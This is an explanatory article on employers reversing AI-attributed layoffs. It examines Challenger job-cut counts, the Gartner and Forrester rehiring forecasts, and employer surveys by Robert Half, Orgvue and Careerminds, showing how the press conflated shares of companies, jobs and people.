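# Employers that reverse AI layoffs, and Gartner's forecast of rehiring by 2027

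## What did the reports of June 2026 say?

Some employers that cited artificial intelligence as a reason for job cuts have since gone back to paying people for the same work, which journalists call the "AI boomerang". Few American employers blamed AI for layoffs before 2025, but by the spring of 2026 they cited it more often than any other reason. In June 2026 the technology sites TechSpot and Tom's Guide and the Pittsburgh television station WPXI reported that many of these employers were reversing their cuts. Readers took from these reports that about a third of the employers had already rehired people or regretted the cuts, and that half of the cuts would be undone by 2027.

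Both numbers depend on what counts as an AI job cut. An AI-attributed job cut here is one for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI was the real cause. A reversal is any return of the work from those jobs to people.

### The three reports

On 9 June, TechSpot published the broadest of the three articles, drawing on research by several firms. It reported that "in some studies" roughly a third of companies that had tried to replace workers with AI had either rehired some of them or expressed regret. The article does not name the studies behind this figure. The figure also combines rehiring with regret, and a company can regret a layoff without restoring any jobs.

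The nearest figure with a named source comes from the staffing firm Robert Half, which reported that 29% of surveyed companies had rehired employees for exactly the roles they had eliminated. TechSpot's article, which took the figure from the magazine Fast Company, also mentioned a November study of 2.4 million workers at 142 companies that found a steady rise in rehiring.

TechSpot then compared forecasts from two research and advisory companies, Forrester and Gartner. In late 2025, Forrester predicted that employers would quietly reverse about half of AI-attributed layoffs, mostly by hiring cheaper labour abroad. In February 2026, Gartner predicted that half of the businesses that had eliminated customer service positions would refill them under new job titles by 2027. The two figures are not directly comparable because Forrester's is a share of layoffs and Gartner's is a share of businesses.

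Tom's Guide's *Half of AI job cuts will be reversed by 2027* relies only on the Gartner forecast. In the text, Amanda Caswell writes that by 2027, half of the companies that replaced human customer service agents with AI will hire them back. The headline differs from this because it counts jobs rather than companies and covers every kind of work, which is closer to what Forrester had predicted.

"Hire them back" also suggests that the dismissed agents themselves will return, whereas TechSpot had described companies filling positions under new names. In March, The Washington Times (2026) had given a third version, in which half of all companies that cut jobs for AI-related reasons would rehire people for similar roles. That is closer to Gartner's forecast, which was about companies that attributed cuts to AI and would rehire for similar work under different job titles.

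WPXI (2026) interviewed Dawn Fay, the operational president of Robert Half. Fay cited a survey of American hiring managers in which 32% of those who had eliminated positions after adopting AI were now rehiring for the same or similar roles. She said employers had expected AI to take on more work than it could handle, and still needed people for judgment, oversight and institutional knowledge (staff's unwritten knowledge of how their organisation works). Robert Half makes money by finding staff for employers, so it has a commercial interest in news that hiring is back. WPXI told viewers that some companies wanted "to hire those workers back", but Fay's figure covers rehiring for roles, which could go to other people.

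Robert Half is thus the source of both 29% and 32%. TechSpot's figure covers only "the exact same roles", while WPXI's includes similar ones. The outlets also describe the percentages as shares of different groups, one of surveyed companies and the other of only those managers who had cut jobs. The choice of group can greatly change what a percentage means. If a pollster asks 1,000 managers, of whom 300 have cut jobs for AI and 96 of those 300 are hiring again, then 32% of the managers who cut jobs have reversed course, but fewer than 10% of all the managers polled have.

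### How Challenger counts AI job cuts

WPXI opened by reporting that employers had cut nearly 90,000 jobs so far that year "because of artificial intelligence". It credited an unnamed Chicago outplacement firm, a company that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. The figure matches the count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm in Chicago.

The firm publishes a monthly total of planned job cuts that US employers have announced, sorted by industry, state and stated reason. CFO Dive reported in July 2025 that the firm's researchers work from public statements and government filings. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, explains that an announced cut may remove an unfilled opening, may take effect at once or over months, and may never happen if circumstances change. It adds that the count does not separate layoffs from attrition, in which an employer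 leaves a post empty when someone quits, and that it misses jobs a company removes in small batches over a long period. The firm notes in its tables that some of the cuts are early retirement offers.

Challenger has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023. Constantz (2024), in *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May*, reported that the firm's tally included both cuts made because the technology had replaced tasks and cuts made to free resources for hiring people with AI experience. The file-storage company Dropbox, for example, let staff go to make room for new hires with AI skills. An employer that cut jobs to pay for AI specialists may never have handed the old work to software, so it would have no particular reason to bring anyone back if the software performed poorly.

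Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) also lists each job cut under a single reason, and the figures for the separate reasons add up exactly to the month's total of 97,006. An employer may mention AI, weak sales and a reorganisation in the same announcement, but the table has no row for combined reasons.

The count could be too high or too low. In early 2024 Andy Challenger, an executive of the firm, told Constantz that it was "certainly undercounting", because companies that mentioned AI drew weeks of headlines, which most preferred to avoid. In the first half of 2025 employers explicitly attributed only 75 cuts to AI, and some 20,000 to technology in general. Challenger told CFO Dive he suspected that employers had labelled some AI cuts a "technological update".

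Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 job cuts under AI for 2025, or 4.5% of the 1,206,374 announced. It lists another 20,219 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Counting all of those as AI cuts would raise the share to 6.2%. The report gives no reason for a further 21,918 cuts.

From January to May 2026, employers attributed 87,714 job cuts to AI and only 1,353 to technological updates. They seem to have become more willing to name AI, which may explain part of the rise in cuts attributed to it. Peter Cappelli, a management scholar at the Wharton School, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that many companies announcing cuts say only that they expect AI to cover the work, which leaves open whether AI caused the cuts.

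Since the summer, the trade magazine Human Resources Director (HRD) has followed Challenger's running total of job cuts attributed to AI. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives the total to the end of July, and *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* gives the total to the end of August, from Challenger's September report. *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) has the latest monthly figures, which Challenger released on 3 December.

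| Period | AI-attributed job cuts announced | Share of all announced cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 4.5% | Challenger, Gray & Christmas |
| January to May 2026 | 87,714 | 22% | Challenger, Gray & Christmas |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 24% | Human Resources Director |
| January to August 2026 | 116,175 | not given | Human Resources Director |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% | Human Resources Director |
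| November 2026 alone | 20,992 | 28% | Human Resources Director |

The share of cuts attributed to AI jumped between 2025 and 2026 partly because total cuts fell. Federal workforce cuts had raised the 2025 total, and announced cuts of all kinds were 41% lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. But the number of AI-attributed cuts also rose, by 160% over the same months. The firm has recorded 214,218 of them since 2023, about two thirds in 2026.

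Employers announced 38,579 AI job cuts in May 2026, a record for any month and 40% of all cuts announced that month. Challenger published that figure on 4 June, five days before TechSpot's article, so the stories about employers changing their minds came out just as AI layoffs peaked. Employers then announced fewer than 9,000 AI cuts in August, September and October combined, including only 1,265 in October, before the monthly total jumped again in November.

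A few large plans can produce a jump like that. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reported that consumer products companies announced the most cuts in November, with 16,807, the sector's highest month since at least 2012. Ohio led the states with 15,790. Procter & Gamble, the household goods company based in Cincinnati, Ohio, had said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it named AI among its reasons. That plan probably accounts for a good part of November's AI figure, and many of the jobs in it may last for years. News reports tend to treat announced cuts as completed ones. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a reprint from the Washington newspaper The Hill, said employers "shed" 75,321 jobs in November, which was the number of cuts they had announced.

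### Companies, jobs and persons

A reversal can be counted by company, job or person, and the three counts can differ widely. Suppose a company dismisses 100 customer service agents and installs a chatbot. A year later it hires 60 "customer success associates" for much the same work, including ten of the agents it dismissed. The reversal rate is 100% by company, 60% by job and 10% by person.

Only those ten are rehires in the strict sense, meaning that the same person returned to the same employer. All 60 posts are refilled roles, meaning that the employer cut a job and later filled it, or one much like it, with either the former employee or someone new. Journalists and survey firms often use "rehire" for both. The Washington Times described a survey by the outplacement firm Careerminds in which about a third of companies with AI layoffs had rehired for 25% to 50% of "the roles they cut".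 Its next sentence, on companies that had restored more than half, referred to "those fired". Readers who treat the two phrases as equivalent will think that far more people got their jobs back than the survey can show.

The share of companies that rehire can differ even more from the share of jobs restored when employers vary in size. Suppose ten companies cut jobs for AI. One cuts 10,000 and the other nine cut 100 each, for a total of 10,900. If five of the small companies each refill 20 positions, half of the companies have rehired, but fewer than 1% of the jobs have come back. If the five include the large company and all of them refill every position, 95% of the jobs have come back, and the share of companies is still half. A forecast about half of companies is compatible with either outcome, so the headline in Tom's Guide does not follow from the text below it.

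In a later forecast, reported by Human Resources Director, Gartner expects that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because of AI. This figure neither confirms nor corrects the earlier one, which did not count people and was for an earlier date.

No official statistic can show which forecast is more accurate. AI layoffs are usually part of wider restructuring, so, as The Washington Times noted, there is no reliable national count of workers who lost a job to a chatbot and later regained it. Challenger's monthly reports include announced hiring plans, but they sort these by industry and month and don't link new jobs to earlier cuts. About 72% of the 678,188 hires that employers announced from January to November 2026 were for seasonal jobs, according to Human Resources Director.

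## What did Gartner forecast, and will half of AI job cuts be undone?

Between June 2025 and October 2026, Gartner made three forecasts related to AI job cuts: one about plans to cut staff, one about companies that rehire after cutting, and one about individual employees. It did not forecast that employers would undo half of all AI job cuts, and all three forecasts could come true while most of the jobs stayed cut. Forrester's forecast was closer to the headlines of June 2026, because it predicted that employers would reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI.

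### Plans to cut staff

On 10 June, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027, half of the organisations that had expected to shrink their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. This forecast can come true without anyone being rehired, because a company that planned to dismiss 500 customer service agents and then kept them would count towards the half. The company arguably would not count if it dismissed the agents and later rehired them, because it would have carried out its plan.

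Gartner published the forecast with a March 2025 poll of 163 customer service leaders, 95% of whom said they planned to keep human agents to "strategically define AI's role". This is weak support for the forecast, since a manager who intends to cut 1,000 agents to 100 also plans to keep human agents. Gartner did not report how many of the 163 had planned large cuts, or how many of those had changed their minds. It also referred clients to a report that called rehiring human agents the latest trend of 2025, which may have encouraged readers to read a forecast about companies dropping planned cuts as a forecast about rehiring.

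Fisher (2025), in the trade press article *AI Won't Kill the Customer Service Agent*, pointed out that even under Gartner's forecast, half of the companies planning large cuts would still make them. Gartner had also predicted that AI would handle 80% of routine customer service queries on its own by 2029, and Fisher found it hard to imagine that much automation without job losses.

Gartner's analysts expected job losses too. In September, Gartner (2025) repeated the forecast, and its analyst Kathy Ross said the firm expected "fewer human agents, but not completely agentless organizations". Gartner also predicted that none of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue, would have eliminated all human customer service by 2028. That prediction is much safer than the forecast, because it would hold even if each company kept only one human agent.

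### Companies that rehire

On 2 February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar functions, "but under different job titles". The June 2026 reports are based on this forecast.

The title of Gartner's announcement refers to companies that cut customer service staff because of AI, while the text refers to companies that attributed any headcount reduction to AI. This explains why TechSpot limited the forecast to customer service while The Washington Times applied it to all AI-related job cuts. Gartner's analysts probably meant customer service, since both of those quoted work in that part of the firm and the accompanying survey covered nothing else.

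Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders around the world in September and October 2025. In December, Gartner (2025) reported that only 20% of them, about 64 people, had reduced the number of agents because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and served more customers. Among the companies surveyed, only theirs could have reversed an AI job cut, and Gartner published no figure for how many had. Even if it had, a percentage based on 64 randomly chosen companies would have a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction.

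The survey is therefore evidence that AI job cuts were uncommon in customer service in late 2025. The case for reversals comes from the analysts' reasoning. Ross argued that broader economic conditions had influenced most recent cuts, and that companies would have to reinvest in people as they ran into AI's limits. Her colleague Emily Potosky said that AI "simply isn't mature enough" to fully replace agents' expertise, empathy and judgment.

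Gartner made similar points in other publications from the same months. In January, Gartner (2026) estimated that only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 had resulted from AI making employees more productive. In March, Gartner (2026) warned that companies cutting staff quickly risked "expensive rollbacks", and Potosky said they were cutting agents "to fund AI", which was not ready to take over. By May, Gartner (2026) had also reported that staff cuts did not appear to produce returns on AI investment.

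If employers dismissed people before the software could do their work, some of those employers will need people again, but this doesn't make 50% a better estimate than 20% or 80%. Ross's point about the economy also complicates the forecast. A company that cut agents because sales were falling, and mentioned AI in the announcement, has no reason to rehire when its chatbot performs poorly. It might rehire when sales recover, and it would then count towards Gartner's half even though AI had little to do with either decision.

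The same 321 leaders also expected to keep shrinking their teams. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) reported that over 80% of their organisations expected to have fewer agents within 18 months, or by the spring of 2027, mainly through attrition, hiring pauses or layoffs. In April, Gartner (2026) added that 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or planned to make them by the end of March 2027, and that 63% were reducing headcount gradually through attrition.

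Many companies can rehire even as their teams shrink. Suppose a company dismisses 100 agents in 2025, doesn't replace another 50 who quit in 2026, and then hires 20 "customer success specialists" for similar work in 2027. It has rehired in Gartner's sense, but it employs 130 fewer people than before.

### Employees who return by 2029

Gartner's third forecast is the only one expressed in numbers of people. On 9 September, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029, 30% of the employees laid off because AI had replaced them "will need to be rehired", often at a significantly higher cost. It argued that cuts erode institutional knowledge and leave fewer junior staff to promote later. It also expected employers to compete harder for workers because the labour force is flat or shrinking in much of the world.

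Five days later, the technology site TechRadar rounded the 30% up to "a third" in the headline of *A costly mistake?* (Cawley, 2026). The June reports had already made "a third" familiar as a share of companies that had rehired or felt regret. A reader who saw both headlines could easily have mistaken a forecast about employees in 2029 for confirmation of a survey result about employers in 2026.

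Gartner (2026) reissued the forecast on 28 October with two changes in wording. In September it had written that employers would need to rehire these people, and in October it wrote that employers would rehire them. These claims differ because an employer that needs its former staff may fail to get them or decide to manage without them. The October title also added a condition, that the 30% would return "if Organizations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning". If far fewer people have returned by 2029, Gartner could reply that employers took its advice and planned better.

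The evidence issued in October concerns that condition. In the Australian edition of its announcement, Gartner (2026) cited a July survey of 297 chief human resources officers, which found that only 19% of organisations had effective workforce planning. This suggests that most employers plan badly, but it doesn't show how often those employers end up rehiring, which one would need to know to arrive at 30%.

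The forecast also covers only employees whom AI actually replaced, not everyone whose job cut was attributed to AI. Gartner itself says employers often name AI when something else drove the cut. If employers attributed 10,000 cuts to AI but software had taken over only 2,000 of those jobs, 30% of the employees replaced would be 600 people.

### Forrester's forecast

Forrester scheduled its predictions for 2026 for public release on 28 October 2025, three months before Gartner's rehiring forecast. In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester wrote, "We expect half of AI-attributed layoffs to be quietly reversed", and added that the jobs will return offshore or at lower wages. "Layoffs" could mean rounds of dismissals, but the mention of returning jobs suggests that Forrester was counting jobs.

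Forrester's public summary gives no deadline. However, the press release for its technology and security predictions described them as a guide to "the year ahead", and ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* reported that Forrester expected the wave of rehiring in 2026. The end of 2026 is therefore the natural deadline, but later accounts dropped it. In August, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) repeated the forecast without a date. Its headline also presented the rehiring as already happening and implied that the dismissed workers themselves were returning, although Forrester had predicted only that the jobs would return.

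Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* also raised the forecast from "half" to "over half", with no new evidence. It predicted that automation and AI would eliminate 10.4 million American jobs, or 6% of the total, by 2030. Forrester thus expects employers to reverse many of the early cuts but still expects AI to reduce the number of jobs over the decade.

ITPro quoted Forrester's reasoning from the full report, which Forrester sells to clients. Forrester wrote that many firms "haven't determined what AI can actually offer" and so end up rehiring for roles they had eliminated. It also cited a survey figure on employers' regret. As with Gartner's forecast, these are reasons to expect some reversals, but they don't explain why the share should be half.

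### What the forecasts mean for 10,000 job cuts

Suppose 100 companies each cut 100 jobs and name AI as the reason. A year or two later, 50 of them refill ten jobs each under new titles. Gartner's February forecast would then have come true, because half of the companies rehired, but only 500 of the 10,000 jobs, or 5%, would have returned. Gartner set no minimum number of rehires, so one new hire at each of the 50 companies would arguably be enough, and that would bring back 0.5% of the jobs.

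Forrester's forecast would require the companies to refill 5,000 jobs. All 100 companies could refill half of the jobs they cut, or 50 companies could refill all of theirs. Gartner's October forecast would require 3,000 of the dismissed employees to return, assuming that AI really had replaced all 10,000 and that Gartner means "rehired" in the strict sense.

| Forecast | What it counts | Deadline | Evidence published with it | What would have to happen in the example |
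|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, June 2025 | Organisations that planned large customer service cuts | "By 2027" | Poll of 163 customer service leaders | Nothing, since it concerns cuts that companies never make |
| Forrester, October 2025 | Layoffs attributed to AI | End of 2026, by implication | Survey figure on regret | 5,000 jobs return |
| Gartner, February 2026 | Companies that attributed cuts to AI | "By 2027" | Survey of 321 customer service leaders | 50 companies rehire, with no minimum number of jobs |
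| Gartner, October 2026 | Employees replaced by AI | "By 2029" | Survey of 297 heads of human resources | 3,000 people return |

One of these forecasts can come true while another fails. If the companies filled 5,000 of the jobs with new workers abroad, Forrester's forecast would be right, but Gartner's forecast for 2029 would be wrong, at least on a strict reading, because none of the dismissed employees would have returned.

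Gartner's October figure is also hard to reconcile with the popular version of its February forecast. A reader of Tom's Guide would expect half of the jobs to be back by 2027, whereas Gartner expects 30% of the replaced employees to be back by 2029. The share of jobs restored could be higher, because other people could fill some of the remaining jobs, but Gartner has not forecast that share.

### How to tell whether a forecast came true

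"By 2027" can mean before 2027 begins or before it ends. As of early December 2026, employers have less than four weeks left under the first meaning and almost 13 months under the second. Trade publications reported the deadline differently. National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI* gave it as "by next year", and Outsource Accelerator's *AI-led customer service layoffs set to reverse by 2027* gave it as "within three years". Gartner was more precise about the planned layoffs, which its April release described as running "through 1Q27", meaning to the end of the first quarter of 2027.

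The changed job titles make Gartner's February forecast harder to check. Searching job advertisements for the old titles will miss the rehiring that Gartner predicted, and counting every new title in customer service will overstate it. In the survey of 321 leaders, 42% said their organisations were hiring for specialised posts such as AI strategists and conversational AI designers. Designing a chatbot's conversations is related to an agent's work, so on a generous reading it might count as a similar function. The survey also found that 75% of the leaders were moving existing agents into new roles within customer service. These moves involve no hiring, but from the outside the new titles could look like refilled roles.

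Forrester's forecast is clear enough about what it counts, but it is hard to test. Forrester predicted that employers would reverse the cuts "quietly", and that much of the work would go to cheaper workers "under the guise of AI". An employer that wants customers or investors to believe software does the work has reason not to announce that people do it. The forecast would therefore be consistent with either no public reversals or many. The June 2025 forecast is even harder to test, because companies seldom publish their staffing plans or announce that they have dropped one.

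Gartner announced its February forecast without a method, a range or a probability. The 50% is a share of companies, not a measure of Gartner's confidence. If 40% of the companies rehire, readers could disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or nearly right. If Gartner had forecast a share between 35% and 65% with 80% confidence, outsiders could score the forecast alongside its others. In a notice attached to its research, Gartner says the contents are opinions that readers should not take as "statements of fact", and that it does not guarantee their accuracy.

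Gartner could test its February forecast fairly without much difficulty. It could ask the 64 or so leaders who had cut agents because of AI how many people they had since hired, for what work, and whether any of them had worked there before. The sample would be small, but the answers would distinguish between companies that hired again, jobs that were restored and former employees who returned.

### Commercial interests and past accuracy

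Gartner and Forrester both sell advice on the problem they describe. Gartner's *Why Your Headcount Strategy Matters More Than AI Downsizing* warns of "costly reversals" and invites readers to fill in a contact form for help with their workforce strategy. In October Gartner published the 30% forecast together with its new planning framework and an advertisement for its human resources conference in Sydney. Forrester's *Predictions 2025* likewise offered readers a guidance session to discuss its forecasts.

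Gartner sells planning advice, so it has an interest in predicting that companies will regret cutting staff without a plan. That does not make the prediction false, and Gartner's interests are mixed. Its clients also include technology providers, which would presumably prefer to hear that AI can replace human agents.

If Gartner's earlier forecasts had proved accurate, that would be a reason to trust these, but independent checks are scarce and old. In the late 1990s, Australian journalists compared predictions that Gartner and its competitors had made earlier in the decade with the situation in 1998. They reported in Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* that the firms had done very well on established technology such as mainframes and storage, and less well in new or fast-changing fields.

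Gartner correctly doubted in 1996 that office workers would give up their PCs for stripped-down network computers. But it had wrongly expected large companies to connect every desktop through a fast networking technology called ATM by 1997. Some of its other forecasts came true later than predicted. In 1991 it predicted that by 1994 most leading software design tools would support object-oriented programming, a way of building programs from reusable parts, but this took until 1998. The journalists found many other predictions hard to rate because the analysts had worded them so cautiously.

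Computerworld also reported that in a 1997 internal review, Gartner judged 71% of 400 planning assumptions from 1992 accurate. Gartner was assessing its own work, and the review is almost thirty years old, so it is weak evidence of how accurate its analysts are in 2026. The journalists' finding about fast-changing fields is more relevant, since customer service AI is one of them.

Forrester's more recent review of its own record, *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?*, lists four hits and two misses. Forrester chose which predictions to include, so the list doesn't show that two thirds of all its predictions were accurate. Some of the hits are easy to verify, such as the prediction that the satellite internet service Starlink would reach 6 million subscribers.

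Others depend on looser evidence. Forrester had predicted that three out of four companies trying to build ambitious systems of AI agents on their own would fail. It counted this prediction as correct partly because MIT had reported that 95% of organisations investing in generative AI were getting no return, and Forrester estimated that AI agents were doing about as badly. The MIT figure measures returns on generative AI in general, not how many in-house projects failed. If Forrester judges its layoffs forecast in the same way, it could treat a survey of employers' regrets as if it were a count of restored jobs.

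Competitors and customers have complained about the lack of such records. In *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, Nucleus Research, a smaller analyst firm, said it had yet to see a track record from any of its peers and challenged Gartner to publish one. Nucleus graded its own 120 predictions over 12 years and claimed 94.2% accuracy. One technology chief told Tech Monitor that he had bought no analyst reports in five years but would gladly subscribe to an independent review of which predictions had come true.

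## How many employers say they have rehired or regret the cuts?

Three companies that sell staffing, workforce planning or outplacement services have surveyed employers about whether they reversed their AI job cuts. About a third of the employers that had made such cuts had hired for the work again in the staffing and planning companies' surveys, compared with about two thirds in the outplacement company's survey. In the two surveys that asked about regret, more than a third of employers expressed it.

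### All managers, or only those who cut jobs?

Most of the June reports take their figure from Robert Half's survey of more than 2,000 American hiring managers, which Fortune (2026) dated to April. TechSpot reported the result as 29% overall, with higher rates in finance (44%), human resources (35%) and technology (32%).

Robert Half has reported its rehiring figure in two ways, as a share of all employers and as a share of only those that had cut jobs. *The AI hiring paradox*, its article for employers, reports that "3 in 10 employers" eliminated positions after adopting AI and later added them back. *Navigating the AI era*, a summary of its research, gives the figure as "3 in 10 who eliminated positions".

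Suppose that 400 of 2,000 managers surveyed had cut jobs after adopting AI. If 32% of those 400 brought the jobs back, that is 128 managers, or 6.4% of everyone surveyed. If the 32% instead refers to all 2,000 managers, then 640 brought jobs back, which is impossible if only 400 had cut any. This second reading requires at least 640 managers, almost a third of the sample, to have cut jobs after adopting AI. If exactly 640 did, all of them must have brought the jobs back.

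Other surveys make that unlikely. Gartner found that only 20% of customer service leaders had reduced the number of agents because of AI. At that rate, only 400 of the 2,000 managers in Robert Half's sample would have cut jobs, as in the example. In early 2025 the planning software company Orgvue found that 46% of American leaders at large organisations reported AI redundancies. At that higher rate, 920 of the managers would have cut jobs, and 640 reversals would mean that 70% of them had backtracked, more than twice the rate Orgvue later found.

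Robert Half's own representatives have also used the narrow version. In an interview with WPXI, Dawn Fay gave the 32% as a share of "those who eliminated positions". Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* gave the company's Canadian rate on the same base, as 34% of hiring managers who had eliminated positions after implementing AI, from a survey of 1,365 managers. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* and *AI driving hiring growth* described the 34% in much the same way, although the second put the number of managers at 1,500.

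The narrow reading is therefore probably right, but confirming it would require the wording of the original question, which is on neither of Robert Half's two pages. The company could have asked every manager whether they had eliminated a role because of AI and later refilled it, in which case the 32% is a share of all managers surveyed. Or it could have asked about cuts first, then asked only the managers who had made some whether they had refilled a role, in which case the 32% is a share of that smaller group.

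Journalists have had to guess which managers Robert Half's rehiring figure covers. Thubron, in *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI*, took the figure from CNBC and reported that 32% of US hiring managers had cut a role and later rehired for it. IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy* presented the same CNBC figure as a share of only those managers who had eliminated roles. Thubron's version makes reversals seem several times as common as IBISWorld's does, unless nearly every employer has cut jobs for AI.

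The gap between 29% and 32% matters much less. TechSpot and IBISWorld both give 44% for finance, so the two totals probably come from the same survey. The 32% figure may include similar roles as well as identical ones, but then the finance figure should have risen too. If about 400 managers had cut jobs, either total would have a margin of error of four to five points, which is larger than the gap.

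The rates for individual fields are even less reliable. If those 400 managers were spread evenly over eight fields, finance would have 50, and 44% would be 22 people. The margin of error would be about 14 points, so finance's lead over human resources and technology could be due to chance.

Robert Half's wording also doesn't specify why employers made the cuts. It refers to positions that employers eliminated "after implementing AI", whereas Thubron's version refers to roles eliminated "primarily due to AI". An employer that installed a chatbot in January and cut jobs in June because sales had fallen would fit Robert Half's description but not Thubron's.

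### How many hired again, and for how many jobs?

According to Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026), 32% of organisations that made redundancies on the promise of savings from AI had to rehire staff. Orgvue's partner Watermelon Research surveyed 300 human resources managers in the United States between 11 and 25 September 2025, and Orgvue published the results in March 2026.

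Orgvue's whole sample was 300 managers, and it did not report how many of their organisations had cut jobs to save money with AI. The number may be small. When Orgvue asked for the primary reason for redundancies, 43% named economic conditions and 31% named restructuring, leaving 26% for all other reasons. If all of that 26% had named AI and all 300 managers had answered, the group would contain 78 organisations, of which about 25 had rehired, and the margin of error would be about ten points. The group would be larger if it also included organisations that hoped for AI savings but cut jobs mainly for another reason.

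*AI-led layoffs* (2026), from the outplacement firm Careerminds, found much higher rates. Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. The survey ran from 12 to 14 February 2026, according to a methods note published by Innovative Human Capital. Of the companies that had made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% for more than half.

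The press has reported this survey's result as both "a third" and "two thirds". The Washington Times' figure of a third covers only the first of these two groups. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* added the two shares and reported that two in three employers were already rehiring "laid off staff". Adding them is reasonable if both percentages have the same base, but Careerminds asked about roles, not the people who had held them. In payroll data described in Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), only about 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to their former employer.

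| Survey | When employers answered | Who answered | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, United States | April 2026 | More than 2,000 hiring managers | Probably managers who cut jobs after adopting AI and then brought some back | 29% or 32% |
| Robert Half, Canada | Not given | 1,365 hiring managers | Managers who cut jobs after adopting AI and then brought the same or very similar ones back | 34% |
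| Orgvue | September 2025 | 300 US human resources managers | Organisations that cut jobs for AI savings and then rehired staff | 32% |
| Careerminds | February 2026 | 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs | Companies that refilled 25% to 50% of the roles they cut for AI | 32.7% |
| Careerminds | February 2026 | The same 600 | Companies that refilled more than half of those roles | 35.6% |

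The four results near 32% measure different things. A manager who cut 40 jobs and refilled one would count towards the Robert Half and Orgvue figures. That manager's company would be in neither Careerminds row, because it refilled less than a quarter of the roles.

The surveys disagree. Orgvue found that about 32% of organisations had rehired anyone, while Careerminds found that a larger share had refilled more than half of the jobs they had cut. The surveys were five months apart, and some employers will have started hiring again in that time, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

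The way Careerminds asked about the cause of layoffs may explain part of it. More than three quarters of its respondents said their organisation had laid people off because of "technological advancements like AI". That wording also covers older automation, such as self-service websites, and employers may reverse those cuts at a different rate. It also makes AI layoffs look far more common than in other sources, although Careerminds included only employers with recent layoffs.

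Another possible explanation is which companies the percentages are based on. Careerminds describes 32.7% as a share of companies with AI-led layoffs and, in the next sentence, 35.6% as a share of "companies surveyed". When it asked whether refilling the roles had cost more than the cuts saved, the answers added up to 100%, and none of them covered companies that had refilled nothing. Careerminds may have put that question, and perhaps the others about rehiring, only to companies that had rehired. If so, the 68% would mean only that companies that rehired usually restored a good part of what they had cut, and it would not be a rehiring rate.

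Taken at face value, the Careerminds answers also allow a rough estimate of the share of cut jobs that were refilled, which the other surveys do not. If every company cut the same number of roles, that share was between about 26% and about 60%. At the low end, a third of the companies refilled 25% of the roles they had cut, slightly more than a third refilled just over 50%, and the rest refilled none. At the high end, the same groups refilled 50%, 100% and nearly 25%. Forrester's forecast of half lies within this range, but so would a forecast of 30%. The true share could be outside the range if some companies cut many more roles than others.

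Careerminds also reported that 52.1% of employers had rehired for eliminated roles within six months and that "a further 17.8%" had begun rebuilding within three. Anyone who rehired within three months also did so within six, so the 17.8% are a separate group only if the 52.1% counts employers that rehired between three and six months. In that case, about 70% had acted within six months.

Only 2.1% of companies waited more than a year to rehire, but the survey's design almost guaranteed that result. Careerminds surveyed people who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, and a company that dismissed staff in August 2025 could not have waited more than a year to replace them by February 2026. Companies that take two years to rehire would be counted among those that had not rehired.

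### How many regret the cuts?

The most quoted figure for regret is 55%, from an earlier Orgvue survey. The research company Vitreous World questioned 1,163 senior leaders online in February and March 2025. According to Orgvue's *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2025), 450 of them were in the United States, 350 in Britain and 150 in Canada, with the rest in Ireland, Australia, Malaysia, Singapore and Hong Kong. Leaders in the United States, Britain, Canada and Ireland worked at organisations with more than 2,000 employees, and the others at organisations with more than 500.

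Of these leaders, 39% said they had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of that group admitted they had been wrong. That is about 250 of the roughly 454 leaders who had made cuts, or 21% of everyone surveyed. The title of Orgvue's press release, *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), doesn't mention that the 55% covers only leaders who had made cuts, so a reader could easily conclude that more than half of all businesses regret AI layoffs.

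Orgvue also worded the answer more strongly in its full report than in the release. In the release, leaders admitted to "wrong decisions about those redundancies", while in the report's summary they "made the wrong decision in making those redundancies". A leader who thinks the company should have dismissed ten different engineers could agree with the release's wording without wishing the company had kept all the jobs. Orgvue did not publish the question or the possible answers, so it is unclear which wording is closer to what leaders agreed to.

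Regret was highest in the United States, at 62%, and lowest in Canada, at 43%. In Britain it was 50%. The Canadian figure represents about 28 of the roughly 65 leaders who had made cuts, and its margin of error is about 12 points. Some of Orgvue's other figures are inconsistent. It put the share of American leaders who had made AI redundancies at 48% in the text and 46% in the chart, and the British share at 34% in the text and 32% in the chart.

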